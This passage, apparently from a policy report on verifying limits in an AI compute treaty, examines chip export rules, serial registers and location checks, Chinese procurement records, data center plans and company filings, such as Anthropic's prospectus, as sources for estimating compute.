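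The Commerce Department's new rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, is meant to close this opening. It requires licenses for data centers anywhere that give Chinese-owned companies more than a set amount of computing, and for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for some US-related buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). The computing limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*. At 40% of peak speed, that many chips would reach the draft treaty's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about 39 days. A customer could therefore comply with the US rule and still break a strict AI agreement, even without spreading the work across unrelated providers.

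### What tracing would add to a chip register

Some proposed agreements would require parties to register every advanced chip with its serial number, owner and location. Koopmanschap and Barten's plan to track chips from the factory to a monitored data center would produce such a register. This would make tracing easier, because a monitor would no longer have to prove who smuggled a chip. A registered chip in the wrong building, or an unregistered one anywhere, would itself be evidence of a violation.

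Civilians could help find such chips. Reporters already obtain photographs from sellers, and they could check any legible serial number against the register. The register's operator could answer questions about individual numbers without publishing the full list, which companies and governments would want to keep secret. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use. If the government publishes those figures, outsiders could compare them with trade records and satellite estimates.

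The register would still depend on people examining the hardware. In the Super Micro case, the stickers and the count of 2,107 servers would have matched a paper register. Allen also cites reports of smugglers copying the serial numbers of servers already in China onto other machines before an inspection. A chip that proves its identity electronically would be harder to counterfeit than a sticker.

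It could also help to prove its location. The Chip Security Act, which has support from both parties in Congress, would in the form its sponsors introduced in 2025 require exporters to give controlled chips a way to verify where they are. One method is to send the chip a question from a computer at a known place and time the signed reply. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond and have to go both ways, so:

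maximum distance (km) = round-trip time (milliseconds) × 100

A reply within 20 milliseconds means that the chip is no more than 2,000 kilometers away. If the request came from Kuala Lumpur, the chip can't be in Guangzhou, about 2,500 kilometers to the northeast. An operator can make the chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but can't make it look closer. The check fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to reply from a decoy machine, an electronic version of the dummy servers. A chip that stops responding might be broken, disconnected or stolen, and someone would have to visit the site to find out which.

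Nvidia has introduced a tool for detecting smuggling, Fleet Intelligence, according to TRT Haber's *Nvidia CEO'su Huang, "karmaşık ve geniş" tedarik zincirinin, çip kaçakçılığına zemin hazırladığını*. Civilian monitors would benefit only if Nvidia or a government published the results, and Nvidia shouldn't be the only one to check them, because it has changed its account of chip diversion. Older chips may also lack the features needed for a reliable location check.

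Tracing would give poor early warning. The alleged Super Micro scheme began around October 2023, and the public learned of the charges in March 2026, although the Commerce Department had put a hold on shipments to the buyer some time before. Nine consecutive ninety-day training runs could have finished in those 29 months. Outsiders can also miss enough chips to break a strict limit. C4ADS traced $13.4 million in shipments, and at Earthmade's prices that sum would buy about 380 H100s. This is a tiny share of the trade, but more than the 320 needed to break the draft treaty's main limit in ninety days.

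Tracing would be more useful for finding out how a violation happened and which companies took part. It could also deter some intermediaries. A freight company or server maker has a legal business to lose, and it may be less willing to help a smuggler if a reporter could connect the company to an unregistered chip years later.

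## Chinese-language documents and procurement records

Customs and court records can show how restricted chips reached China, but seldom who ended up using them. Documents written inside China sometimes identify those users. Chinese public bodies publish a lot about what they buy and build, partly because many public purchases require open bidding and partly because local officials want to attract investors.

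| Document | What a monitor may learn from it |
|---|---|
| Tender and award notices | Buyer, specification, winning supplier, price |
| Local investment approvals | Owner, site, budget and planned capacity, often before construction |
| Environmental and energy reviews | Expected electricity use, cooling, backup generators |
| Completion filings | When builders finished |
| Company registries | Owners, founding date, shared addresses and phone numbers |
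| Academic papers and patents | Hardware used in experiments, and who works with whom |
| Job advertisements | The equipment and software that staff will run |
| Local news | Ceremonies, contractors, delays |

### How to read a tender

A buyer publishes a request describing what it wants, suppliers bid, and the buyer publishes an award notice naming the winner. The example award notice below appeared on China's government procurement site on 17 June 2026, as described in Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026).

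| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Buyer | Shandong Computing Center, also called the National Supercomputing Center in Jinan |
| Project | AI workstations and graphics cards |
| Products | "RTX5090" and "DGXSPark" |
| Brand | Yixin |
| Quantity | One batch |
| Winner | Qiyuan Jiasu (Tianjin) Technology |
| Price | 148,500 yuan (about $22,000) |

The buyer has been on the Entity List, the US Commerce Department's export blacklist, since 2021. The two products are an Nvidia graphics card and a small Nvidia desktop AI computer. The brand column lists Yixin, the winning bidder's own brand, so an analyst who searched that column for Nvidia would have missed the record.

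The specification is ambiguous. The standard RTX 5090 needs a US license to go to China, but Nvidia also makes versions for the Chinese market with a "D" in the name, and whoever filled in the form could have left the letter off. The desktop computer is sold openly in China, though the blacklist still bars this buyer from having it. The notice doesn't give the quantity, but each of these products costs at least about $2,000, so the total price implies a batch of at most about ten. The record is decent evidence that a blacklisted institution can order Nvidia products, but so few machines could not train a large model.

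Other records give more detail. Baptista (2026), in *PLA-linked Chinese university bought Nvidia H200 chips despite US blacklist, records show*, reviewed 26 procurement and corporate records for Reuters. Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does research on missiles and military aircraft, bought two H200s in October for 874,700 yuan. In January its cybersecurity school had awarded two seven-month contracts for access to servers with eight H200s each. An analyst can check whether the price of the larger contract makes sense:

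441,700 yuan ÷ (8 chips × 5,100 hours) ≈ 10.8 yuan per chip-hour

Another 2026 announcement listed access to H800s, an older Nvidia chip, at 10 yuan per chip-hour. The university therefore seems to have paid a normal price for using all eight chips around the clock. A much lower price would have suggested that it was sharing them, or that the notice named the wrong chip.

At 40% of peak speed, the sixteen rented chips could do about 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP in seven months, about twelve times the 10^22 FLOP at which the draft treaty would start to require approval. These two small contracts could therefore matter to a monitor, and no satellite would have found two servers. However, the contracts covered both adapting existing models and reinforcement learning, and this work may have been many separate jobs. The records also gave little information about where the servers were or how the suppliers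 had obtained the chips.

An award doesn't prove that the buyer received the hardware it names. Suppliers can fail to deliver or substitute other hardware, and some buyers name an Nvidia chip only to indicate the performance they want. An award is still better evidence than a request, because, as Baptista notes, Chinese law requires procurement agencies to verify that a supplier can fulfill an order before they announce the winner.

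### Studies of Chinese military contracts

The largest published studies of these records come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. A 2021 CSET study of 343 award notices from April to November 2020 found that most suppliers of AI equipment to the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, were private companies founded after 2010. CSET released the data, with seven variables copied from each contract, as *Raw Data Used in the Production of Harnessed Lightning*.

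McFaul, Bresnick and Chou (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion*, used a much larger sample of 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. They picked out the notices with keyword searches and a language model, used the model to extract names and prices, and checked a subset by hand. They found 1,560 winners and researched the 338 that had won at least twice. Almost three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. These companies won 764 contracts, more than state-owned firms did, but their contracts averaged $170,000, compared with $747,000 for state-owned firms.

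The classification relies on what companies say about themselves, and McFaul and colleagues accept that many of the apparently private companies have indirect ties to the state. They also conclude that the PLA significantly expanded its AI purchases. The number of notices from May to December rose from 1,039 in 2023 to 1,249 in 2024, an increase of 20%, though they report it as 16%. But the PLA may simply have published more of its contracts. The notices that included prices totaled $535.5 million over two years, a tiny part of a military budget of several hundred billion dollars a year.

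Requests contain more technical detail than awards. *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026) examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from the same two years. The PLA asked for tools to support commanders' decisions, detect American ships and submarines, and make deepfakes. Most projects had small budgets and deadlines of three to six months, which suggests they were experiments. There were roughly three requests for every award notice in the earlier study, so a monitor who counted requests as purchases could greatly overestimate what the PLA bought.

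Some procurement requests name specific chips. In *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, McFaul and Bresnick report that a PLA laboratory asked for sixteen H100s in May 2025 to run Chinese language models for research on electromagnetic and infrared modeling. They report hundreds of requests for advanced American-designed hardware between 2023 and 2026, but say they cannot tell from these requests how much of the hardware the PLA uses.

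In *How the PLA Continued Procuring Nvidia AI Chips After U.S. Export Controls*, Costello (2026) analyzed more than 3,800 records for WireScreen, a commercial data firm. He traced 374 companies that took part in the procurement and found that suppliers often listed American chips as parts of "domestic" servers. According to The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls*, military buyers sought specific chip models 540 times between 2019 and 2025, and nearly half of these requests were for the A100 or A800. The 540 requests are not a count of violations, because the period begins three years before the chip controls.

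Thubron reports in *China's military obtained Nvidia chips despite US export controls, report claims* that Costello said the data proved "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. That claim is too strong for procurement records alone. As Thubron points out, the findings don't prove that every attempted purchase succeeded, and many of the records involve a single eight-chip server or rented computing. Still, military buyers would be unlikely to keep publishing such requests for years if suppliers never filled them.

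None of these datasets includes classified contracts. Probasco and colleagues found no request for a major weapons system among the 9,000 in their dataset, and McFaul and colleagues note that a company that does well on a public contract may then be invited to bid on secret ones. A monitor might therefore see a project's early experiments but lose track of the project once it became important.

The records also miss some important buyers, because private companies generally don't have to publish tenders. McFaul and Bresnick observe that commercial laboratories, not the government, develop China's most capable models. Tenders can reveal a good deal about military and university use of AI, but a limit on the largest training runs would mainly affect companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, and monitoring those companies requires records about buildings.

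### Planned data centers in the desert

In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on Chinese plans to install more than 115,000 Nvidia chips in data centers in the western deserts. Its reporters read investment approvals, bidding papers and company filings, and confirmed a construction site outside Yiwu, in Xinjiang, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Secures 115,000 Nvidia AI Chips to Build Data Centers*, which counts about 30 data centers. The Decoder reports 39, in Xinjiang and neighboring Qinghai, and says the plans called for H100s or H200s, which US rules had barred from China. The documents did not explain how the companies would get the chips.

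US officials doubted that the Chinese projects could obtain the 115,000 Nvidia GPUs they planned to use, according to RCR Wireless News' *China aims to deploy 115,000 Nvidia AI GPUs*. Their doubt was reasonable, since these projects alone would have needed about four-fifths of the 140,000 chips that were smuggled in 2024, by CNAS's median estimate.

A monitor could test the plans against satellite images. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so 115,000 chips would need about 150 MW of IT power, a little less than Huawei's site at Horinger. RCR Wireless News reports that most of the capacity was to go into one state-backed compound. Cooling equipment on that scale would be easy to see. If the developers had spread the chips evenly over 39 sites, each site would have needed about 4 MW and would have looked like many other buildings.

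The approvals are good evidence that developers wanted local officials to believe they would install these chips. The developers may have had firm offers from smugglers, or they may have named the best-known chips to make their proposals look serious, in the hope of getting cheap land or subsidies.

### The "East Data, West Computing" program

Many Chinese data centers belong to "East Data, West Computing", a national program launched in February 2022 to move computing from the crowded east to western regions with cheap land and renewable power. The program has eight regional hubs and ten data center clusters, including one at Horinger. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025), a study of the program for an Estonian think tank, draws mostly on Chinese government pages and Chinese news.

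Official plans were often a poor guide to how much capacity was in use. Hanso cites a Beijing telecommunications association that found only 34% to 41% of rack space in use in three of the western clusters, compared with the 76% reported around Horinger. A monitor who assumed those three clusters were full would overestimate their equipment by a factor of about two and a half to three. The association said many western centers mainly stored data. Zhongwei, one of the three clusters, now pays builders only after they have found customers and installed equipment, to stop them from putting up empty buildings.

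Targets can be even further from reality. Zhongwei's target, which appears in local government documents, is 8 × 10^20 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic by 2027. That equals about 800,000 H100s, or roughly ten times what Horinger has now. All of Ningxia, the surrounding region, had about 31,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2024. Hanso thinks the target is unfeasible.

Chinese documents also don't always specify the number format of a FLOP/s figure. A data center planned in Shuanghe, near the border with Kazakhstan, is to provide 5 × 10^18 FLOP/s. That is about 5,000 H100s if the figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, but about 75,000 if it is for ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, which an H100 does roughly fifteen times more slowly. The announced investment of 2.3 billion yuan makes the lower number much more likely, because at the prices in the Earthmade smuggling case, 5,000 chips in servers would cost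 about 1.2 billion yuan and 75,000 would cost about 18 billion.

National totals have a similar problem. Hanso quotes a provincial department in Shaanxi as saying that the United States had 31% of the world's computing power in 2021 and China had 27%, and that it expected China to be ahead by 2025. These figures cover all kinds of computing, so they can't be compared directly with Epoch AI's estimate that China has about 10% of AI compute, and a monitor shouldn't use them to estimate how many AI chips China has.

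### Matching records with other evidence

A document is most useful to analysts when they can compare it with evidence its author didn't control. Epoch AI, for instance, accepted a local notice that Huawei had completed a building at Horinger in September 2026 partly because an August image showed little construction still under way. If a document records a chip purchase, a later academic paper describing experiments on the same type of chip would suggest that the order had arrived.

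Company registries can help identify a supplier. The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* (2026) compared Nvidia's list of more than 120 Chinese partners with procurement records and found that at least 23 had won bids since 2022 from blacklisted or military-linked buyers. The records didn't show that every deal included Nvidia products. Nvidia said that companies in its partner network don't necessarily receive its products.

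One partner, Changkuai, had a website registration number belonging to Hygon, a blacklisted chip company. All ten of Changkuai's recent patents list the same three inventors, whose names also appear on patents from two other blacklisted companies. One matching name would be weak evidence because so many people in China share names. Three matching names and the registration number make a close connection very likely, though they don't show who controls Changkuai.

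### Shrinking access

Foreign researchers have lost access to many Chinese sources since 2022. New rules on sending data abroad took full effect in September 2022, and China's internet regulator reviewed CNKI, the main academic database, because it held personal information and sensitive data about industry and technology, according to Ithaka S+R's *Reflecting on Restricted Access to a Chinese Research Lifeline*. In April 2023, CNKI cut foreign users off from theses, conference papers, statistical yearbooks and the census. Times Higher Education's *China block on foreign access to journal portal ‘damages knowledge’* (2023) cites an estimate that CNKI holds more than 90% of China's scholarly publications.

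Kitco's *China's top financial data provider restricts offshore access due to new rules* (2023) reports that the company databases Qichacha and Tianyancha stopped serving overseas users, and that the financial data provider Wind restricted what those users could see. The restrictions extended to patents and procurement documents, according to investingLive's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. *China clamps down on access to public data* (McFall, 2023), which draws on the Journal's reporting, attributes the restrictions partly to American think tanks' research on links between China's military and its civilian companies.

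If that is right, monitors can lose a source by using it. CSET published its raw data in 2021, but in 2026 Probasco and colleagues left out references to individual documents, which were sensitive and no longer online. They invite readers with questions to contact them, but nobody can check the quotations independently the way rival analysts can check a satellite image.

The closure is far from complete. Reuters and Radio Free Asia found their 2026 records on public Chinese websites, and in The China Project's *Cut off from China's data and info, overseas academics, analysts get crafty* (2023), researchers said they had managed to continue their work. Many now save a copy of a page as soon as they find it. Radio Free Asia links to an archived version of the Jinan notice, and Hanso cites archived versions of most of his official sources. Others buy data from companies such as WireScreen, although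 readers without a subscription can't easily check the results. Monitors who want to verify a future agreement should start archiving before anyone signs it, because officials may remove older records once those records could embarrass them.

Secrecy can also hurt China. In the South China Morning Post's *A portal to China is closing, at least temporarily*, one scholar said that foreign observers "tend to assume the worst about China" when they lack detailed information. Under an AI agreement, a government that hid ordinary building records could make a legal data center look suspicious.

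### Risks to people in China

People in China face much greater risks from this work than researchers abroad. In April 2023, China passed a counter-espionage law that widened what could count as spying, and the authorities targeted the local offices of the consultancies Bain, Mintz Group and Capvision, according to Taipei Times (2023). Police questioned Bain's staff in Shanghai. A Chinese colleague who downloaded a restricted record for a foreign monitor might be accused of espionage, even if the record had once been public.

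Monitors can reduce the danger by collecting documents only from outside China and never asking people there to fetch them. They can also leave out the names of junior staff, since tender notices often list a contact person who had no part in deciding what to buy. Withholding the source documents, as Probasco and colleagues did, may protect people too, but readers then have to trust the analysts. An independent reviewer could privately check the quotations against the originals.

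### Local-language sources in nuclear research

Nuclear researchers also depend on people who can read local documents. Much of the early public evidence about the Khan network was in German, from a 1979 television report to later court cases. In a 2017 report for the International Panel on Fissile Materials, the physicist Hui Zhang used Chinese-language sources to reconstruct when China's plutonium and enrichment plants had operated. Chinese documents can also mislead. Analysts used some to support a widely rejected claim that China might have 3,000 warheads.

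Most of the Chinese nuclear sources are historical, because the government publishes very little about its current weapons program. Records about AI, by contrast, often appear within weeks of a purchase or before construction starts, because local governments compete for data centers and want to publicize them. This helps AI monitors, but officials might stop publishing the records if an agreement gave them a reason to hide computing capacity.

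### Whether monitors pay too much attention to China

Western groups can be accused of watching China more closely than their own countries, and on military procurement the charge is largely fair. All the contract studies described here are about China, and McFaul and Bresnick use theirs to argue for tighter American export controls. A spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington told The Wire China that the United States uses national security as a pretext for blacklisting Chinese companies. A Chinese official could easily dismiss these studies as serving one side.

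The objection is weaker for data centers. Epoch AI's database began with American sites, and the Federation of American Scientists' study covered Memphis as well as Ajman. American permits and most federal contract notices are also public, so Chinese researchers could use them to study American data centers in the same way.

A one-sided choice of subject affects which violations researchers find, even though it doesn't make any particular tender false. If American and Chinese groups monitored only each other's countries, each government could claim that its record was clean because its own researchers had found nothing. CSET's method would work on Pentagon contracts with little change, and a study that applied the same search terms to both militaries would be harder for either government to dismiss.

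## Company filings, budgets and capital spending

The largest AI companies seldom appear in procurement records, but many of them or their suppliers have to report to investors. Nuclear analysts have long used a similar source, the budgets that governments send to legislatures.

### A nuclear weapon in a budget table

The National Nuclear Security Administration, which makes US warheads, publishes a detailed budget request each year, along with long-term plans for its warheads and factories. In February 2004, it requested about $28 million for the Robust Nuclear Earth Penetrator, a bomb meant to burrow into the ground and destroy bunkers. The Bush administration said it was only studying the weapon, but the request also included a five-year projection of about $485 million. The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, pointed out that the projection cast doubt on that claim,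 and arms control groups made the same argument. Officials replied that the later sums were a placeholder in case Congress approved development. Congress refused the money for 2005, and the administration dropped the project in October 2005.

The table revealed a plan before construction began, which no satellite could have done. It didn't prove that the government had decided to build the bomb, and the method works only on states that publish such details. China's published defense budget, for example, has no separate line for nuclear weapons.

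### What companies have to disclose

A company whose shares trade in the United States files quarterly and annual reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the market regulator. Large companies must file within 40 days of the end of a quarter and 60 days of the end of a year. They usually have four business days to report an important contract outside their ordinary business. Before selling shares or bonds to the public, a company must publish a prospectus describing its finances, plans and risks. It doesn't need a public prospectus if it sells bonds only to large institutions, and data center developers have raised billions of dollars that way.

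The notes to the accounts are often more useful than the headline figures. They list purchase commitments, such as orders for chips or cloud computing, and leases, including those for buildings that aren't open yet. A company must also say if a single customer provides 10% or more of its revenue, though it can usually withhold the name. Nvidia, for example, reported that two unnamed direct customers provided 39% of its revenue in the quarter to July 2025. Its direct customers include companies that build servers for others, so even the names might not have shown who ended up with the chips.

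No rule requires a company to report how many AI chips it has, where they are or what it trained on them. The legal test is roughly whether a reasonable investor would consider a fact important. That test covers a $100 billion computing contract but probably not one training run.

### What Anthropic's prospectus reveals

Anthropic announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft prospectus (Anthropic, 2026). It published the document on 26 October and priced its shares on 18 November (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI also filed confidentially in June (ABC News, *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, 2026), but it does not plan to list until next year (Hürriyet Daily News, *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*). A company can keep its draft secret until 15 days before it starts presenting the offer to investors (AllMind, *Anthropic IPO Preview*), so outsiders may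 have to wait months for OpenAI's figures.

Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, from Tom's Hardware, calculates that $2.38 billion of this went to serving paying customers and at most $640 million to free users. At least $5.93 billion, or 66%, therefore went to training, research and the company's own use of its Claude models.

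That figure gives a monitor a rough ceiling on training. Suppose an H100 costs $2 an hour to rent, an illustrative price. Then $6 billion buys 3 billion H100-hours, equal to about 690,000 H100s running day and night for six months. At 35% utilization:

3 billion hours × 3,600 seconds × 10^15 FLOP/s × 0.35 ≈ 3.8 × 10^27 FLOP

This is more than seven times Epoch's estimate for Grok 4. Anthropic surely didn't put all of it into one model, since the money also paid for experiments and internal use, but nobody can tell from the filing how large the biggest run was. Anthropic describes its compute as a single shared resource and doesn't disclose how much goes to training, research and serving. It gives no figures for gigawatts or the share of each chip type.

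The filing gives more detail about suppliers. The table combines Tom's Hardware's list with a later figure for Google from Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*.

| Supplier | Main hardware | Commitment ($ billion) | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | Google's chips, leased | 161 | Five years from delivery |
| Google | Google's chips | 121 | 2033 |
| SpaceXAI | Nvidia chips | Up to 120.5 | 2029 |
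| Amazon | Amazon's cloud, including its own chips | At least 110 | 2036 |
| Microsoft | Microsoft's cloud, with Nvidia chips | At least 44.9 | 2033 |
| Nscale | Nvidia chips | Up to 44.6 | 2033 |
| Lambda | Nvidia chips | 41.3 | 2034 |

These contracts give monitors some advance notice, because Anthropic usually books compute 12 to 18 months ahead. Monitors can also compare the contracts' value with the supplier's computing capacity. The SpaceXAI deals will cost about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. At $2 an hour for each H100-equivalent, that would rent about 2.1 million of them, nearly twice the capacity of Colossus 2. Either SpaceXAI has much more capacity than that one site, or Anthropic is paying well above $2 an hour. An analyst could start to work out which by studying recent satellite images.

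One party to a contract may disclose it before the other does. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* reports that a SpaceX filing revealed the deal between Anthropic and Elon Musk's company, initially $1.25 billion a month. Similarly, the IAEA learned of Iran's undeclared uranium when the supplier state confirmed the sale.

Anthropic's total commitments were harder to establish. The company left the figure blank in the first public version of its IPO filing, and outside estimates using different definitions ranged from $518 billion to $807 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045*. A week later the company gave a total of $895.4 billion, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing*. That total excludes $125 billion to $150 billion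 for Google's chips and more than $20 billion for AMD's, because those deals have no fixed dollar commitment. SpaceXAI's share is less firm than the rest because either side can cancel on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

Press accounts of a long filing can also be wrong, so monitors should take their numbers from the filing itself. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, puts first-half research spending on compute and infrastructure at $9.7 billion, which is more than the company spent on compute and infrastructure for all purposes. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, dates $417 billion of contracts to 31 December 2025, but two other outlets put Anthropic's purchase commitments on that date at about $55 billion.

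A prospectus must also describe the company's strategy, which monitors can compare with its public promises. In September, Anthropic's chief executive called for developers to slow progress at the frontier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the company will host outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does.

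### From chip revenue to H100-equivalents

Most of the chip sales figures behind Koopmanschap and Barten's balance also start from company accounts. Epoch AI estimates sales for Nvidia, the largest seller, in five steps.

1. Take Nvidia's data center revenue and remove the networking equipment. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, this reduced $115.3 billion to $102.3 billion.
2. Remove another 1% to 5% for software and cloud services.
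3. Divide the rest among types of chip, mostly using what Nvidia's executives told investors. In the last quarter of that year, for example, they said that the new Blackwell chips had brought in $11 billion, about a third of data center sales.
4. Divide each amount by an average price, taken from press reports and analysts. Epoch uses $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 sold in 2024 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a Blackwell chip in the common GB200 system.
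5. Multiply the number of chips by their speed relative to an H100.

To see how the errors arise, suppose a chipmaker reports $40 billion in quarterly compute revenue, 97% of it from hardware, and sells only GB200 chips, at an average price of $37,500. Each chip is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit arithmetic and draws 1,200 watts.

chips = $38.8 billion ÷ $37,500 ≈ 1.03 million

computing capacity = 1.03 million × 2.5 ≈ 2.6 million H100-equivalents

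IT power = 1.03 million × 1,200 watts × 1.74 ≈ 2.2 GW

The 1.74 is Epoch's allowance for the other equipment in a data center. Over Epoch's full price range, the capacity would be between 2.3 and 2.9 million H100-equivalents. The mix of chips affects the estimate about as much as the price does. If a third of the revenue had come from H100s at $25,600 each, the company would have sold more chips, about 1.2 million, but less total capacity, 2.2 million H100-equivalents.

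Outsiders have had one good chance to check the method against Nvidia's own figures. Jensen Huang said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells, excluding China. Epoch's model gives 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The errors partly cancel, so in H100-equivalents the model is only about 7% too low. As with the centrifuge estimate at Natanz, this wasn't a blind test, because Epoch adjusted some of its prices after Huang's statement. The result is still impressive for a method that relies on published accounts and reported prices.

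The other chipmakers disclose less. Google buys its chips through Broadcom, so Epoch estimates Google's spending from what Broadcom tells investors, then works out a price from the cost of the parts and Broadcom's likely profit margin. For Huawei, Epoch relies on outside analysts. Cambricon, a smaller listed Chinese chipmaker, publishes the number of units it makes and sells, which Google does not.

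Epoch AI has said it is least confident about Amazon's chips, for which it used indirect evidence. In March 2026, it cut its estimate for one generation from about 2.5 million chips to 1.4 million because of Amazon's own disclosures.

Epoch AI also estimates who owns the chips, but its *Data on AI Chip Owners* notes that most leading developers don't own the chips they use. Anthropic's list of suppliers shows how much ownership and use can differ. An agreement that limited each developer's compute would therefore depend more on estimates of use than of ownership. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* covers use separately, but companies publish less evidence about it.

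### How far capital spending narrows the estimate

Capital spending, or capex, is what a company pays for long-lasting assets such as buildings and servers. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to figures the Financial Times compiled after the companies' first-quarter results. By July, Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion and Alphabet to between $195 billion and $205 billion.

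Epoch AI estimates that an AI data center costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of IT power, including $26 billion for servers and networks and $12 billion for land, buildings and utility works. Dividing the $725 billion by these figures gives very different estimates of capacity, depending on what the companies bought.

| Assumption | IT power |
|---|---|
| Half the money goes to new AI data centers | 9.5 GW |
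| All of it goes to new AI data centers | 19 GW |
| All of it goes to servers and networks for existing buildings | 28 GW |

None of these is likely to be exactly right. Amazon's total includes warehouses, all four companies buy ordinary servers, and some of the money pays for sites that won't open until 2027 or later. Companies also define the total differently, and Microsoft, for example, includes some leased equipment.

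The type of chip widens the range further. If the ratio varies from 790 to 1,240 H100-equivalents per megawatt, as it does among the American sites described earlier, the same spending could buy between 7.5 million and 35 million H100-equivalents. By contrast, Epoch's estimate of a single site's power is usually accurate to within a factor of 1.4. Spending totals are therefore a poor substitute for satellite images, but they cover sites that nobody has located. If a company's spending implied 5 GW of new capacity and monitors could find only 1 GW, they would have good reason to ask about the rest.

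People reading company filings would learn nothing about a small violation. At the prices in the Earthmade smuggling case, the forty servers needed to break the draft treaty's main training limit in ninety days cost about $11 million, or 0.005% of Amazon's planned spending for the year.

Disclosure may improve for a while, because the companies need to borrow more. In June, Epoch AI found that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Lenders will want to know what they are financing, though much of what they learn may stay private.

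### Singapore's invoices and Microsoft's leases

Nvidia's annual report for the fiscal year ending in January 2025 attributes 18% of its revenue to Singapore, a country with few large data centers, but it counts revenue by billing address. According to the report, customers use Singapore to centralize invoicing, and shipments there were less than 2% of revenue. A Singaporean minister told parliament that physical deliveries there were below 1%. After the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, some commentators and members of Congress took Singapore's large share of revenue as a sign that chips were leaking to China.

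The suspicion had some basis, since later prosecutions show that some smugglers did use Singapore, but the 18% figure was not evidence for it. A monitor needs to know whether a table lists countries by billing address, customer headquarters or destination, which is often explained a few lines below the number.

The mistake about Microsoft came from reading too much into a small change. In February 2025, analysts at the investment bank TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had canceled US leases for a couple of hundred megawatts of data center capacity. They suggested that it might have more capacity than it expected to need, and many reports treated this as a possible retreat from AI. Microsoft replied that it still planned to spend more than $80 billion that fiscal year, though it might adjust its pace in some areas. It spent about $88 billion that year and nearly $35 billion in the following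 quarter.

The analysts may well have been right about the leases. A company can drop one site because of delays, price or the expected loss of a customer's business, while building faster elsewhere. TD Cowen itself linked some of the change to OpenAI moving work to other suppliers. Under an AI agreement, someone could similarly mistake one canceled lease for proof that a company was cutting its compute to comply.

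### What the filings leave out

Many important companies publish no detailed accounts. OpenAI, DeepSeek and ByteDance are private, and Huawei doesn't disclose in its annual report how many AI chips it sells. Private developers' disclosures about their hardware are mostly voluntary. Hugging Face found that Zhipu AI was the only notable developer to mention Huawei's chips in its training documents. DeepSeek has reportedly used them too but hasn't disclosed this in its model documentation. A state that wanted to hide a computing program could assign it to a company with no outside investors.

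Accurate revenue figures can leave out what a company's chips are used for. In 2022 the SEC fined Nvidia $5.5 million for failing to tell investors in 2017 that cryptocurrency miners were behind much of the growth in its sales of gaming chips. Nvidia settled without admitting or denying the charge. Its revenue figures were correct, but readers would have been misled about who was buying the chips. Revenue figures for AI chips have the same limitation because they combine sales for training and inference.

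The figures also arrive late. A ninety-day training run that began at Anthropic on 1 April 2026 would have ended before July, but the public didn't see the company's spending for that quarter until 26 October. Now that Anthropic is listed, the delay should shrink to about six weeks, which would still be too slow to stop a run in progress.

### False filings and false declarations

Companies have strong legal reasons not to lie in these documents. If a US prospectus contains an important false statement, investors who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that it meant to deceive them. The company's directors and the banks that sold the shares may also be liable unless they took reasonable care to check. Chief executives and chief financial officers personally certify quarterly and annual reports, and can face up to 20 years in prison for willfully certifying a false one.

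A state that makes a false declaration under a treaty faces much less certain consequences. The IAEA's board found in September 2005 that Iran had failed to comply with its safeguards agreement, fourteen years after the first undeclared import, and reported Iran to the UN Security Council the following February. The council could impose sanctions only if none of its five permanent members vetoed them. No court could try the officials responsible for the missing declarations. However, the IAEA can send inspectors to check a declaration, while investors mostly rely on auditors the company pays.

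Investor filings and declarations to inspectors could be useful together because they give companies opposite incentives. A developer usually wants investors to think it has plenty of compute, but under a limit it would want inspectors to think it has little. If it told the truth to one and lied to the other, a civilian with both figures might notice the difference. For this to work, governments would have to publish at least the declared totals. They could also criminalize false chip declarations under domestic law and require a named executive to certify each declaration.

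Such a law would deter a company acting alone much better than one whose government wanted it to cheat, because the government would decide whether to prosecute and could order the company to keep quiet. US law already lets officials excuse companies from some accounting and record-keeping duties in matters of national security.

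## Insiders, victims and public reporting

A government can order a company to keep quiet about a violation, but the company's staff will still know. A secret project may also harm outsiders, who then have their own reasons to report it. Since 1945, scientists have been looking for ways to use such reports against secret nuclear weapons.

### Inspection by the people

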